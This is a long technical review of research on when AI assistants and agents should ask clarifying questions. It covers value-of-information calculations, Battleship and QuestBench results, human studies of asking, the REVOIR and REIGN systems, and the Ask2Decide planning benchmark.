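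Suppose the two best tiles, A and B, have a 40% and a 30% chance of containing a ship. The Captain can ask a question that is equally likely to get a yes or a no. A yes would raise A to 70% and lower B to 10%, while a no would lower A to 10% and raise B to 50%. By shooting at A after a yes and at B after a no, the Captain would have an average chance of 60%. Multiplying by 0.95, a 5% penalty for asking, gives 57%. This is more than the 40% chance without asking, so the Captain should ask. This is a value-of-information calculation in which the outcome is the next shot.

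### Better questions and poor shots

The table shows results for people and two models, Meta's small Llama-4-Scout and OpenAI's GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. The targeting score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship tiles found.

| Captain | Targeting score | Questions per game | EIG per question (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.615 | 8.2 | 0.35 |
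| Shot aid alone, no questions | 0.614 | 0 | – |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.367 | 14.9 | 0.24 |
| Llama-4-Scout, question aid | 0.393 | 14.8 | 0.47 |
| Llama-4-Scout, shot aid | 0.685 | 14.3 | 0.27 |
| Llama-4-Scout, question and shot aids | 0.741 | 13.9 | 0.48 |
| Llama-4-Scout, all three aids | 0.764 | 15.0 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 | 0.716 | 8.0 | 0.47 |

The researchers also compared Captains on the same boards, where the one that sank all the ships in fewer shots won. With all three aids, Llama-4-Scout's win rate rose from 8% to 82% against people and from 0% to 67% against GPT-5. Its 54 games cost $1.44 in model fees, compared with $143.83 for GPT-5 without aids. The question and shot aids made almost no difference to GPT-5, and the researchers did not try the timing aid on it because of the expense.

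The question aid nearly doubled the information in Llama-4-Scout's questions and cut the share with an expected information gain (EIG) of zero from 18.5% to 0.2%. Its targeting score rose by only 0.026, and the older GPT-4o gained only 0.021 from a similar improvement in its questions. The gains were small because both models shot at the wrong tiles even after getting informative answers.

The shot aid made the biggest difference. With no questions, it matched the people, who asked eight per game, and easily beat Llama-4-Scout, which asked fifteen. Better questions raised Llama-4-Scout's score by 0.056 when it had the shot aid, about twice as much as without it. The corresponding gain for GPT-4o was only 0.026, so good shooting did not always make good questions much more valuable.

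The timing aid also helped. Without it, Llama-4-Scout tended to ask all its questions at the start, before any shots had narrowed down the possibilities. People and GPT-5 asked several early on and saved some for later. Grand and colleagues note that these stronger players asked fewer questions overall. But the best Captains in the study, the two weaker models with all three aids, used nearly all 15 questions, so asking few questions is not a sign of skill when there is no penalty for asking.

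Information gain is a better guide when the whole task is to identify something, because a weak player has no separate action to get wrong. Grand and colleagues also tested a version of *Guess Who?* in which the model has eight yes-or-no questions and one guess to identify a character from among 100. Choosing questions by EIG and calculating the best guess raised GPT-4o's success rate from 62% to 90% and Llama-4-Scout's from 30% to 72%. Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) had models identify a hidden object by asking open-ended questions. Across 858 games, a one-standard-deviation increase in information gain was associated with 43% shorter games.

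### Puzzles with one missing fact

A Battleship score depends on both how well a player asks questions and how well they shoot. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests question-asking separately, using puzzles that each lack exactly one necessary fact. The model must pick, from a list of possible questions, one whose answer would make the puzzle solvable.

One type of puzzle involves stacking blocks. In a simplified example, blocks A, B and C are on a table, nothing is on A, and the goal is to put B on A in as few moves as possible. Block D could be on the table, on B or on C. If D is on B, the solver has to move it first. Otherwise, the solver can pick up B immediately. The solver should ask whether D is on B, because either answer determines the plan. Asking whether D is on C is not enough, because if the answer is no, D could still be on B or on the table.

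Now suppose the solver knows that D is not on B. It still doesn't know whether D is on C or on the table, but the shortest plan is the same either way, so the correct choice is "No questions needed". QuestBench includes such cases among its block puzzles.

Each logic puzzle consists of rules about an imaginary person called Alice, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and a question about whether she has some other property. The model must find the one unknown property that would determine the answer. For the math puzzles, annotators translated school word problems into equations and removed one number needed for the answer. The benchmark includes these problems both in words and as equations.

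Li, Kim and Wang ran their tests between June 2024 and March 2025, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The best result was 94% on math problems in words and 99% on equations, but only 50% on logic and 47% on blocks. The team also restored the missing fact and asked the models to solve the completed puzzles. These are the results when the models reasoned step by step:

| Puzzle and model | Solved the complete puzzle | Picked the right question |
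|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 89% | 35% |
| Logic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79% | 37% |
| Logic, GPT-4o | 76% | 32% |
| Blocks, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 53% | 46% |
| Blocks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70% | 34% |
| Blocks, GPT-4o | 14% | 16% |

The gap on logic looks larger than it is because the complete puzzles are easier to guess. They have yes-or-no answers, so guessing gets half of them right, while choosing a question means picking from a list of 38 on average. When the researchers considered only puzzles for which the model could solve at least one complete version, the logic results barely changed. But this filter removed hardly any logic puzzles, probably because yes-or-no answers are so easy to guess.

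The block puzzles are better evidence, because a model is unlikely to guess a whole plan. Without step-by-step prompting, Gemini picked the right question 47% of the time overall and 54% of the time on puzzles it could solve. Being able to solve a puzzle helped, but Gemini still often failed to identify what was missing.

Noticing that something is missing is different from knowing what it is. The researchers gave models a mix of block puzzles, 42% of which were incomplete, and allowed "not sure" as an answer. Without a step-by-step prompt, Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o gave that answer on 1% to 5% of them. Across models, the ability to detect a gap correlated only weakly with the ability to name it, at about 0.1 for logic and blocks and just under 0.3 for math.

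Newer models are much better at noticing when facts are missing, at least in logic puzzles. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) extends QuestBench's logic puzzles to cases with several missing facts and tests models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models judged an incomplete puzzle to be complete only 0.6% of the time. However, they were poor at judging how many facts were missing, and when they noticed that a puzzle was incomplete, they could not always identify the facts needed to complete it.

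Some recent tests measure only whether a model notices that information is missing. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reuses QuestBench's word problems as unanswerable questions and gives credit for any refusal, including "I don't know", so a model can pass without knowing what to ask.

### When people choose to ask

*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) studied how the harm a wrong action would do affects people's decisions to ask a clarifying question. QuestBench and Battleship do not vary this harm. In the paper's first experiment, 125 participants chose replies to questions such as "What drinks do you have?", which a customer asks a bartender. The bartender could list everything, only the cocktails, or only the soft drinks, or could ask what the customer wanted.

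The team varied whether customers were equally likely to want each kind of drink or almost certain to want one of them, and whether the bar had four drinks or eight. Listing every drink is always a safe answer, but it takes more effort when there are more drinks. With eight drinks, uncertainty about what the customer wanted raised the odds of asking a question roughly fivefold. With four, it had no clear effect, because people tended to list all the drinks instead. A question is less valuable when a safe option takes little effort, as archiving did in the folder example.

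The researchers modeled this with expected regret, which is how much worse the best available action is, on average, than the action one would choose with full information. This is the same as the value of perfect information. An answer that lists the right kind of drink is worth 1, one that lists the wrong kind is worth 0, and a full list is worth 1 − δ, where δ is the cost of the extra effort. If ε is now the chance that the customer wants the less likely kind, guessing has an expected regret of ε and listing everything has a regret of δ. The best available action therefore has an expected regret of

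min(ε, δ).

The chance of asking rises with the regret along an S-shaped curve. The fitted value of ε was 0.49 under high uncertainty and 0.17 under low uncertainty, and the fitted value of δ was 0.32 with the long list and 0.11 with the short list. With the long list, going from low to high uncertainty raises the regret from 0.17 to 0.32 and the predicted chance of asking from about 49% to 62%. With the short list, the regret is 0.11 at either level of uncertainty, so the predicted chance stays at about 44%.

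The model fits the rate of asking well but the full set of answers less well, partly because people who listed one kind of drink under high uncertainty tended to pick the kind mentioned last. The curve is also too shallow for a strict cost-benefit rule. It implies a 34% chance of asking even when there is nothing to gain, although the experiment didn't test that case.

Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the model predicted new data better than versions without uncertainty or without the penalty for a full list. This is a weak test, because setting either ε or δ to 0 makes the regret 0 everywhere, so both reduced versions predict the same rate of asking in all four conditions. A third alternative, which averaged the regret over all possible answers, also did worse.

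A second experiment, with 120 participants, used instructions instead of questions. In one scenario, a friend asks for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Opening the wrong cabinet does little harm, but other scenarios involved more serious possible mistakes, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to take each action.

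The rating for asking rose by about 20 points when there was more than one possibility, but it was no higher with three than with two. It rose by only 4.5 points when mistakes were more serious. Tsvilodub and colleagues interpret the jump as a threshold, where people consider a question as soon as there is any uncertainty. But asking a friend in the same room may be so easy that it is worthwhile even for a kitchen cabinet, in which case higher stakes would make little difference. Neither explanation can be ruled out, because none of the experiments varied how easy it was to ask.

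### Known possibilities, clear answers and fixed costs

The Battleship aids work because a program can generate the game's roughly one billion valid boards. Nobody has a similar program for everything a user might mean by "tidy up this report". QuestBench makes the search even easier by giving the model a list of questions that includes a correct one. *MIRA-Math* (2026) provides no list, so the model has to ask for the missing value in its own words. A second model holds the value and releases it only if the request is precise enough.

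Answers are also unusually clear in these settings. QuestBench assumes that every answer would be correct, and the Battleship aids assume that every Spotter is wrong 10% of the time. In the human games, though, one Captain asked, "Is red close to green?", and the Spotter said no, although the researchers who later checked the answers all thought the answer was yes. After a run of misses, another Captain accused a partner of lying. Grand and colleagues suggest that a better system would estimate how reliable each Spotter is during the game.

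These games and puzzles either fix the penalty for asking a question or have none. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that QuestBench does not measure how much harm a missing fact would do. In Battleship, players can ask a limited number of questions without penalty, and this affects which player looks best. Llama-4-Scout with all three aids took 21 shots and asked 15 questions per game, while the shot aid alone took about 29 shots and asked no questions. If each question had counted as more than about half a shot, the shot aid alone would have done better, unless Llama-4-Scout had responded by asking fewer questions.

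## Assistants that calculate whether a question is worth asking

The Battleship aids had a program to list the possible boards, but an assistant that gets a request in ordinary language has no such program to list what the user might mean. Its language model can instead generate guesses about what the user wants, predict how the user would reply to a question, and rate how well an action would suit each guess. Two systems from 2026 use these outputs to estimate the value of a question during the conversation, without extra training.

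### The basic calculation

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, describe the simpler system. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a flight to London. The assistant would go through these steps:

1. It lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. Say there is a 60% chance that the user wants the cheapest flight and a 40% chance that they want the fastest.
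2. It works out the value of acting now. The cheap flight has a utility of 10 for the first kind of user and 2 for the second, and the fast flight has 4 and 10. On average the cheap flight is worth 6.8 and the fast one 6.4, so acting now is worth 6.8.
3. It drafts a few questions, such as whether price matters more than journey time, or whether the user has been to London before.
4. It predicts how each kind of user would reply to each question. The questions are multiple-choice or yes-or-no, which keeps the list of replies short.
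5. It adds each possible reply to the conversation, estimates the probabilities again, and finds the best action. A reply about price settles which flight to book, for a utility of 10 either way. A reply about earlier visits leaves the choice as it was.
6. It subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of asking. Before that cost, the question about price is worth 3.2 and the one about earlier visits is worth 0. At a cost of 1 per question, the assistant asks about price.

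After the real reply, the assistant repeats the calculation with its new belief. It acts once no question is worth its cost.

Dong and colleagues tested this on four tasks. In a version of Twenty Questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals, and a correct guess was worth 1. In a medical version, it had to identify one of 15 diseases, and a correct diagnosis was worth 10. In the third task, the agent saw five of a user's past flight choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. In the fourth, the agent shopped online from a request with details removed, so that "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "buy a t-shirt". The models were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025.

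The alternatives were to act at once, to ask a fixed number of questions, to let the model ask whenever it was unsure, or to ask until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The researchers tried several settings for the fixed number and the threshold, and they report that the VoI calculation still matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

The first two tasks share a combined score, which works out to the total for ten animal games and one diagnosis. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, GPT-4.1 scored 14.14 using the calculation and 11.49 using the best confidence threshold. With the threshold, it stopped too early, asking 8.5 questions per animal game and getting 59% of the animals right, compared with 11.8 questions and 76% with the calculation.

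However, asking 20 questions about every animal and 10 about every patient scored 14.40, so the count of 18 apparently treats narrow losses as matches. When the penalty for each question is close to zero, an agent gains little by working out when to stop. At a penalty of 0.05, the same fixed rule scored 6.00. The best fixed rule at that penalty, with 10 questions, scored 8.30, and the calculation scored 9.07. The calculation's main advantage is that nobody has to find a new setting when the penalty changes.

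The calculation did worse when the penalty for each question was high. With Gemini, its lead was largest at a penalty of 0.05, where it scored 5.01 and the best alternative scored 3.65. At 0.10 it scored 1.38, compared with 2.28 for a confidence threshold of 50%. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, worse than the 0 an agent would have scored by asking nothing. An agent with accurate estimates would not lose points on average by asking, so the model must have overestimated the value of its questions.

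Two cases show how the stakes affect when an assistant stops asking questions. In an animal guessing game, the assistant using the calculation stopped after eight questions, with only 55% confidence in its correct guess, an alpaca. With a 90% confidence threshold, it would have continued to question 17. In a diagnosis, stopping at the threshold gave the wrong answer, irritable bowel syndrome, after nine questions. Using the calculation, the assistant continued to question 13 and changed the diagnosis to constipation.

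### Possible intents in the model's own words

Most of these tests had a known list of possible answers, such as 100 animals, 15 diseases or three flights. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues designed REVOIR, a system for requests where nobody has such a list. One example is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" The film came out in 1947, but there are also a 1994 remake and several television versions.

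REVOIR prompts the language model to write five possible readings of the question and merge any two that the same answer would satisfy. Merging removes some of the initial uncertainty that doesn't affect the answer. The model then scores each reading from 0 to 10 for how well it fits everything the user has said. Dividing each score by the total gives a set of probabilities, which the paper calls a particle belief. After each reply, the model can drop unlikely readings and add new ones before scoring them all again.

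Next, the model drafts five questions. For each one, it writes the reply a user might give under each of the five readings, which makes 25 imagined exchanges per turn. After each exchange, the model updates its belief, drafts an answer to the original question, and scores from 0 to 1 how well that answer would suit each reading. These scores replace the true utilities.

For ambiguous questions like this one, the cost of asking depends on the number of words. The user sets one budget for the words they are willing to write in a message and another for the words they are willing to read. The cost of an exchange is

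C = max(0, words written − B_user) / B_user + max(0, words read − B_agent) / B_agent.

A message within its word budget has no penalty. Above the budget, the penalty rises steadily to 1 at twice the budget, so a 60-word reply with a 50-word budget has a penalty of 0.2. REVOIR can keep asking short questions without penalty for as long as it estimates that they will improve the answer, though the tests with word budgets capped it at ten questions. A user who minds being interrupted would need a different penalty function.

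### Acting first and being corrected

Most earlier methods assume that the conversation ends when the assistant gives its answer. In practice, a user who gets the wrong actor can reply that they meant the remake. Acting then also brings information, and REVOIR includes this in the value of acting:

V(act) ≈ R + (1 − w) × (R′ − C′).

Here R is the expected score of the answer now, w is the probability of the most likely reading, R′ is the expected score after a correction, and C′ is the cost of that correction. REVOIR uses 1 − w as a rough estimate of the chance that the user will have to correct the answer.

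Suppose there is a 60% chance that the user means the original film and a 40% chance that they mean the remake. The right answer scores 1, the wrong one scores 0, and each question or correction subtracts 0.1. If the first answer is final, answering at once has an expected score of 0.6 and asking first scores 0.9, so the assistant should ask. If the user can correct the answer, answering at once has an expected score of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, so the assistant should answer at once. With corrections allowed, it reaches the right answer either way, but asking first always lowers the score by 0.1, while the user needs to make a correction only 40% of the time.

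This reasoning holds only if a wrong first attempt does little harm. If a wrong attempt lowered utility by 0.3, answering at once would be worth 0.84 and the assistant should ask. Naming the wrong actor is harmless, but a correction can't restore a folder the assistant has permanently deleted. REVOIR's framework allows a penalty for wrong actions, but the tests where users could make corrections penalized only words.

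### Replacing the task's reward with information gain

To find out what the task's reward contributes, the researchers built a second version of the system, called REIGN, that uses expected information gain (EIG) instead. REIGN has the same prompts for proposing readings and questions, but its reward is the logarithm of the probability that the belief assigns to the true intent.

If the true intent is θ and the belief is b, this reward is log b(θ). The agent doesn't know θ, so it averages over its own belief:

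Σ b(θ) log b(θ) = −H(b),

where H is entropy. The value of acting now is therefore minus the current entropy, and the value of asking is minus the average entropy after the reply. If questions are free and acting brings no information, the difference between the two is

VoI = H(b) − (expected value of H(b′) over the possible replies) = EIG.

Both systems also penalize words in the same way, so comparing them should isolate the benefit of judging a question by the answer it leads to instead of by how much it reduces uncertainty. However, REIGN rescales its reward to run from 0, when the belief is evenly spread, to 1, when it is certain. A question can therefore raise REIGN's reward a lot while barely improving the answer, so the same word penalty does less to limit questions in REIGN than in the other system.

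### Results on ambiguous questions

The first test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. GPT-4o-mini played a simulated user who was given the correct reading of each question, and it also graded each answer from 0 to 1. The main comparison was with ReAct, a common method in which the model reasons briefly in writing before each action and uses no explicit probabilities or costs. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The small budgets are 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user, and the large ones are 400 and 200.

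| Method | Questions, if the answer is final | Score | Questions and corrections, if the user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| REVOIR, small budgets | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, large budgets | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |
| REIGN, small budgets | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| REIGN, large budgets | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |

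The scores all fall within a narrow range. Even when given the reference answer to rephrase, the model scored only 0.619. When the answer was final, REVOIR closed a third to a half of the gap between answering at once and having the reference answer. With small budgets, it scored about the same as ReAct but asked half as many questions.

REVOIR asked roughly half as many questions when it accounted for the user's ability to correct it. The total help it needed, counting both questions and corrections, fell at every budget except the smallest, where it rose from 1.9 to 2.2. The other methods needed more help in total.

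REIGN asked more questions than REVOIR at every budget, but the difference in scale may explain part of this. In runs where the two asked a similar number of questions, a fairer comparison, REVOIR scored 0.011 higher at about two questions, 0.012 higher at about four and 0.013 higher at about five and a half. When users could make corrections, REIGN's best score was slightly higher (0.577 compared with 0.569), but it took 6.9 questions and corrections, compared with 3.6 for REVOIR. In this test, judging questions by their effect on the answer mostly reduced the number of questions and did little to improve the answers.

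The benefit could be larger in a task with more uncertainty that doesn't matter to the result, because REIGN would have more chances to ask useless questions. Here, both systems use the prompt that merges readings with the same answer, so most of the remaining uncertainty already matters to the task.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also checked the simulated user and the grader against nine people. The people agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 conversations. But they agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections, so real users may make fewer corrections than the test suggests. The people also compared answers from REVOIR and ReAct in pairs. They rated 39 of the 96 pairs as equally good, and the grader agreed with their preference in 41 of the other 57.

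Another test used inattentive users, who sometimes gave replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's predictions did not account for such replies. With Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR's scores held up even when most replies were like this, while ReAct's fell.

### More reasoning led to fewer questions

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, could in principle work out when to ask. The researchers tested this by running ReAct with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. At levels above "low", the model asked very few questions, and its answers did not steadily improve. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved similarly. The researchers infer that the models used the extra reasoning to try to improve their answers, not to decide whether to ask.

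The ReAct prompt may also have contributed when users could make corrections. Its instructions allowed the model to commit to an answer sooner and rely on feedback. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped asking questions in that setting, which is a reasonable response to those instructions.

Asking less also makes sense when one answer can cover every reading of the question. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used more than minimal reasoning, it did better by answering immediately than with any method that asked questions. For the film question, it listed the actors from four versions, while GPT-5.4-mini named only the actor from the 1947 version. Listing them all was safe, like the bartender's full list of drinks, because the grader did not penalize length or account for the user's effort in reading it.

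These models are all small, so the results do not show whether the strongest models of late 2026 also ask fewer questions as they reason more.

### Cooking breakfast for a user with hidden preferences

The second test, ADAPT, comes from earlier work by other researchers. An agent makes breakfast in a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects, for a user with hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of these preferences that the finished meal satisfies.

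REVOIR estimates the value of acting by having the model write a plan, predict the state of the kitchen at the end, and check that state against each preference the user might have. It asks all its questions before it starts cooking, while the other methods could also ask during cooking.

The table gives results for users who appeared in neither the training data nor the examples in the prompt. All the methods used Llama 3.1 70B. Reflection-DPO, introduced with the benchmark, is a version of that model trained to ask questions a fully informed teacher would have found useful.

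| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always ask | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, complete profiles, no examples | 33.0% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, no examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Model told the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

With examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% of preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as Reflection-DPO. For users who appeared in the examples or the training data, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% and Reflection-DPO 44.1%. The 56% is a better guide to how REVOIR would do with a new user, because for the 58.8% the prompt included the profile of the user it was serving.

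REVOIR's performance also depended heavily on how it represents its belief about the user. In one version, the model proposes six complete profiles of the user. In the other, it proposes 16 separate preferences and gives each a probability. Without examples, the version with complete profiles satisfied 33% to 36% of preferences, about the same as ReAct, while the version with separate preferences satisfied about 50%. Both versions use the same method to decide when to ask, so calculating the value of information did not help when the proposed intents were poor.

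REVOIR may also have asked too few questions. The researchers set the penalty for each question at only 0.0005, or a twentieth of a percentage point of preferences satisfied. REVOIR still stopped after about two questions, although a model that knew all the preferences did nine points better. The model might not have identified the remaining preferences, or its estimates might have been too noisy to detect small gains. REVOIR might also have stopped early because it estimates the value of only one question at a time.

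### Cheaper rules for when to ask

A simpler rule is to ask until the entropy of the belief falls below a set level. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tried this with the same readings and probabilities that REVOIR uses. They had to tune the level separately for each model and kind of conversation, and the best setting ranged from 25% to 85% below maximum entropy. With Llama 3.1 8B, when users could make corrections, the rule led to 11.9 questions and corrections per conversation and scored 0.541, while REVOIR led to 2.2 and scored 0.564.

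Thresholds on stated confidence have the same problem. In Dong and colleagues' tests with Gemini, the best threshold was 90% when the penalty per question was 0.01 and 50% when it was 0.10.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, points out that an agent's confidence may be low because the task is hard, in which case it should proceed carefully, or because the request is incomplete, in which case it should ask. Matsnev has the agent give two scores at each step, one for its confidence in the next action and one for how much the request leaves unstated about what the user wants. The second score is 0 if the request specifies everything, 0.5 if the agent would be guessing at a preference the user probably has, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent must ask if this score is 0.5 or higher. It produces both scores along with its action,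 so the method needs no simulated replies.

Matsnev tested five models on online shopping and household tasks, after removing details from half the requests. The models were scored by F1, which combines the share of the agent's questions that were justified with the share of incomplete requests on which it asked. On household tasks, the average F1 was 0.39 when the agent gave only a confidence figure and 0.68 with the rating. On shopping, it rose from 0.18 to 0.46.

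These gains are less impressive than they look. When half of the requests are incomplete, an agent that asks every time has an F1 of 0.67. The new method averages about the same on household tasks and well below that on shopping, where GPT-5.1 asked about only a tenth of the incomplete requests. The agents' success rate across five sets of tasks also fell, from 28.6% to 27.0%. Matsnev attributes this to the model using part of its reasoning to judge whether the request was complete.

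The threshold still needs tuning. On household tasks, raising it from 0.25 to 0.75 cut GPT-5.1's F1 from 0.74 to 0.07 but increased DeepSeek-v3.2's from 0.71 to 0.88. The rating also leaves out how much harm a wrong guess would do and how much trouble a question would be to answer. An agent that followed it would ask about a missing color both when the user could return the item for free and when the user couldn't return it at all.

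### Invented intents and utilities

REVOIR avoids this limitation by estimating the stakes, but the estimates come from the same language model that proposes the intents. If the user's real intent is not among the five the model proposes, none of the imagined replies will reveal it. The calculation may then give every clarifying question a value of 0, and the assistant will confidently answer based on the wrong intent.

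The utilities are also guesses. REVOIR scores its own draft answers without a reference answer, so if the model has learned something false about a film, an answer that repeats the error could get full marks. In their tests, Dong and colleagues decided that a diagnosis was worth ten times as much as an animal. Someone would have to make similar judgments for an assistant that books flights or deletes files.

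These systems can also make errors when they update their beliefs. An ideal reasoner's possible beliefs after a reply must average to its belief before the reply, but a language model's estimates may not. Suppose that in the London example the model becomes more confident after any reply. It starts with a 60% chance that the user wants the cheapest flight, and after hearing whether the user has been to London before, it puts the chance at 80% either way. The cheap flight then appears to be worth 8.4 instead of 6.8, so a useless question seems to be worth 1.6. Picking the highest of five noisy estimates makes overestimates even more likely. Errors like these could explain why the calculation by Dong and colleagues led the model to ask too many questions when the penalty for asking was high.

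REVOIR can also waste a good reply, because on the ambiguous questions it drafted only one answer after each reply, and that draft might be weak. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. Suppose each draft has at least a 1 − δ chance of scoring within ε of the best possible answer, and scores span a range D. The best of K drafts then falls short of the best possible answer by at most

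ε + (D − ε)δ^K

on average. If D is 1, ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.2, this comes to 0.24 for one draft and just over 0.05 for five. With one draft, a question is certain to help only if it would be worth more than 0.24 to an agent that always found the best answer.

More drafts would use more computing power, which is already a drawback. With Llama 3.1 8B and small budgets, REVOIR used about 10,600 tokens (pieces of text that the model reads or writes) per conversation, while ReAct used 2,600. With four times the computation, the user answered about two fewer questions and got an answer of about the same quality. The researchers assume that the user's time matters far more than the tokens, and their cost function leaves tokens out. It also leaves out the time the user waits while the model simulates 25 exchanges.

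A version of ReAct that took 20 samples at each step, decided by vote whether to ask, and kept the best candidate scored 0.564 when the answer was final. This was slightly higher than REVOIR's best score of 0.553, but the ReAct version used 73,900 tokens, compared with at most 21,500 for REVOIR.

### Two answers that are useful only together

Both systems calculate the value of a question as if the assistant would act right after the reply, which can make them stop asking too early. For example, the folder from the first section has a 10% chance of being in use and is worth deleting only if that chance falls below 4%. Two colleagues can each say whether it is in use, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the other.

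As before, a single "no" lowers the chance only to 4.5%, so asking one colleague is worth nothing. If both say no, the chance falls to 2%, which makes deleting worth 8 and archiving 6, a gain of 2. Both will say no 45% of the time, so the two answers together are worth 0.9. If asking each question reduces the value by 0.25, asking both has a net value of 0.4, or 0.485 if the assistant skips the second question whenever the first colleague says yes. An assistant that considers one question at a time would ask neither.

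In *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991) noted that the one-step method contradicts itself when used in medical diagnosis systems. It assumes the agent will act after one test, but the agent then considers another test anyway. Considering every possible sequence is impractical because the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of tests.

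Their remedy applies when no single test is worth its cost. It ranks the tests by individual net value, then values the top two as a set, then the top three, and so on. If any set is worth its total cost, the doctor does the top-ranked test and repeats the calculation. For large sets, the method approximates the combined strength of the evidence with a bell curve to avoid working through every combination of results. The method would find the pair of colleagues. *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) similarly allows a single step to consist of several measurements.

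Valuing fixed sets of questions does not help when the first answer determines what to ask next. In the first section, knowing who made the folder was worth 0 because it didn't change the chance that the folder was in use. Now suppose only the maker knows for certain whether it is in use, and the agent must learn the maker's name before asking them. Asking the maker is worth 3.6. Learning the name looks worthless by itself, but learning it and then asking the maker has a net value of 1.6 if each question subtracts 1.

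Choosing questions by information gain has the same flaw. The maker's name gives no information about whether the folder is in use, so a one-step rule that counts only information about use would also skip asking for it. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, note that an agent sometimes has to start with a question that reveals little in order to learn more later. Even the one-step calculation can be too slow for real-time use, because the agent must re-estimate its beliefs after every reply. One alternative they cite, CA-BED, plans over a tree of possible conversations. They instead train a model to choose good questions directly, so most of the computation happens before the conversation starts.

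One-step calculation loses more on some tasks than on others. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study in which it did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a system that diagnosed congenital heart disease. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their systems with a version that looks further ahead. With five questions and five readings, REVOIR would need 625 imagined exchanges per turn to look two questions ahead, instead of the 25 it needs to look one ahead.

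## Planning tasks with facts that matter and look-alikes that do not

The assistants in the last section had to guess how bad a mistake would be. For some planning problems, a program can calculate this. An optimization solver searches for the best plan that follows a set of rules, such as the shortest delivery routes or the cheapest staff roster. Running it with and without a fact shows how much that fact matters. Ask2Decide, a benchmark that Tang and colleagues released in November 2026, uses solvers this way to test whether models ask about facts that change the best plan more often than about similar facts that leave it unchanged.

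### An agent, an operator and a judge

Each of the 43 tasks has three roles. The agent is the model under test. It gets a short request, such as planning the morning's door-to-door rides with the shortest total distance, along with records of addresses, time windows and vehicle capacities. It can ask questions, run a solver and submit plans. The operator, a person or a simulated user, knows some facts about today that are missing from the records or wrong in them. The judge is a program that scores each plan on the true problem and never shows the agent the score.

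The hidden facts are things staff would know: a truck broke down this morning, the vans hold at most 60 crates, or a carer's certificate has lapsed although the records still list it. About half of the 235 hidden facts change a number in the records. The others add a rule, take something out of use, or change what the plan should optimize.

The simulated operator answers only questions about a specific object, such as when vehicle 1 has to be back. A general question like "any other constraints?" gets no facts. Otherwise, the agent could get every fact with one catch-all question, without working out which ones mattered. If a question covers more than three objects, the operator asks for a narrower one. The operator can send at most 15 messages. The agent knows that its first plan counts, so it should ask before it plans. If the operator rejects that plan, the agent can revise it twice.

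Twenty-four of the tasks are the size of textbook exercises. In the eight easiest, the records list six or seven candidate plans and the agent only has to pick one. The next eight require a small optimization model, for example to assign jobs or cut steel bars. The eight hardest involve routing and scheduling. The other 19 tasks are larger, with many named flights, ships or clients.

### Putting a number on a missing fact

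The judge gives each plan a loss between 0 and 1. Write f(x) for the cost of plan x and z for the lowest cost that any workable plan can achieve. If the plan can be carried out, its loss is

ℓ(x) = min{1, (f(x) − z) / |z|}.

A plan that can't be carried out, such as one that uses a broken-down truck, has a loss of 1. A plan that costs 10% more than the best one has a loss of 0.1.

To value a hidden fact, the researchers compare two versions of the problem: one in which the fact holds, and one in which the records are right. An agent that hasn't asked must choose one plan without knowing which version it faces. The fact's label is the loss of the safest plan in its worse case:

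Δ = min over plans x of max{ℓ(x) if the fact holds, ℓ(x) if it does not}.

This is called minimax regret. Savage proposed it in 1951 as a rule for choosing when nobody can assign probabilities to the possible states.

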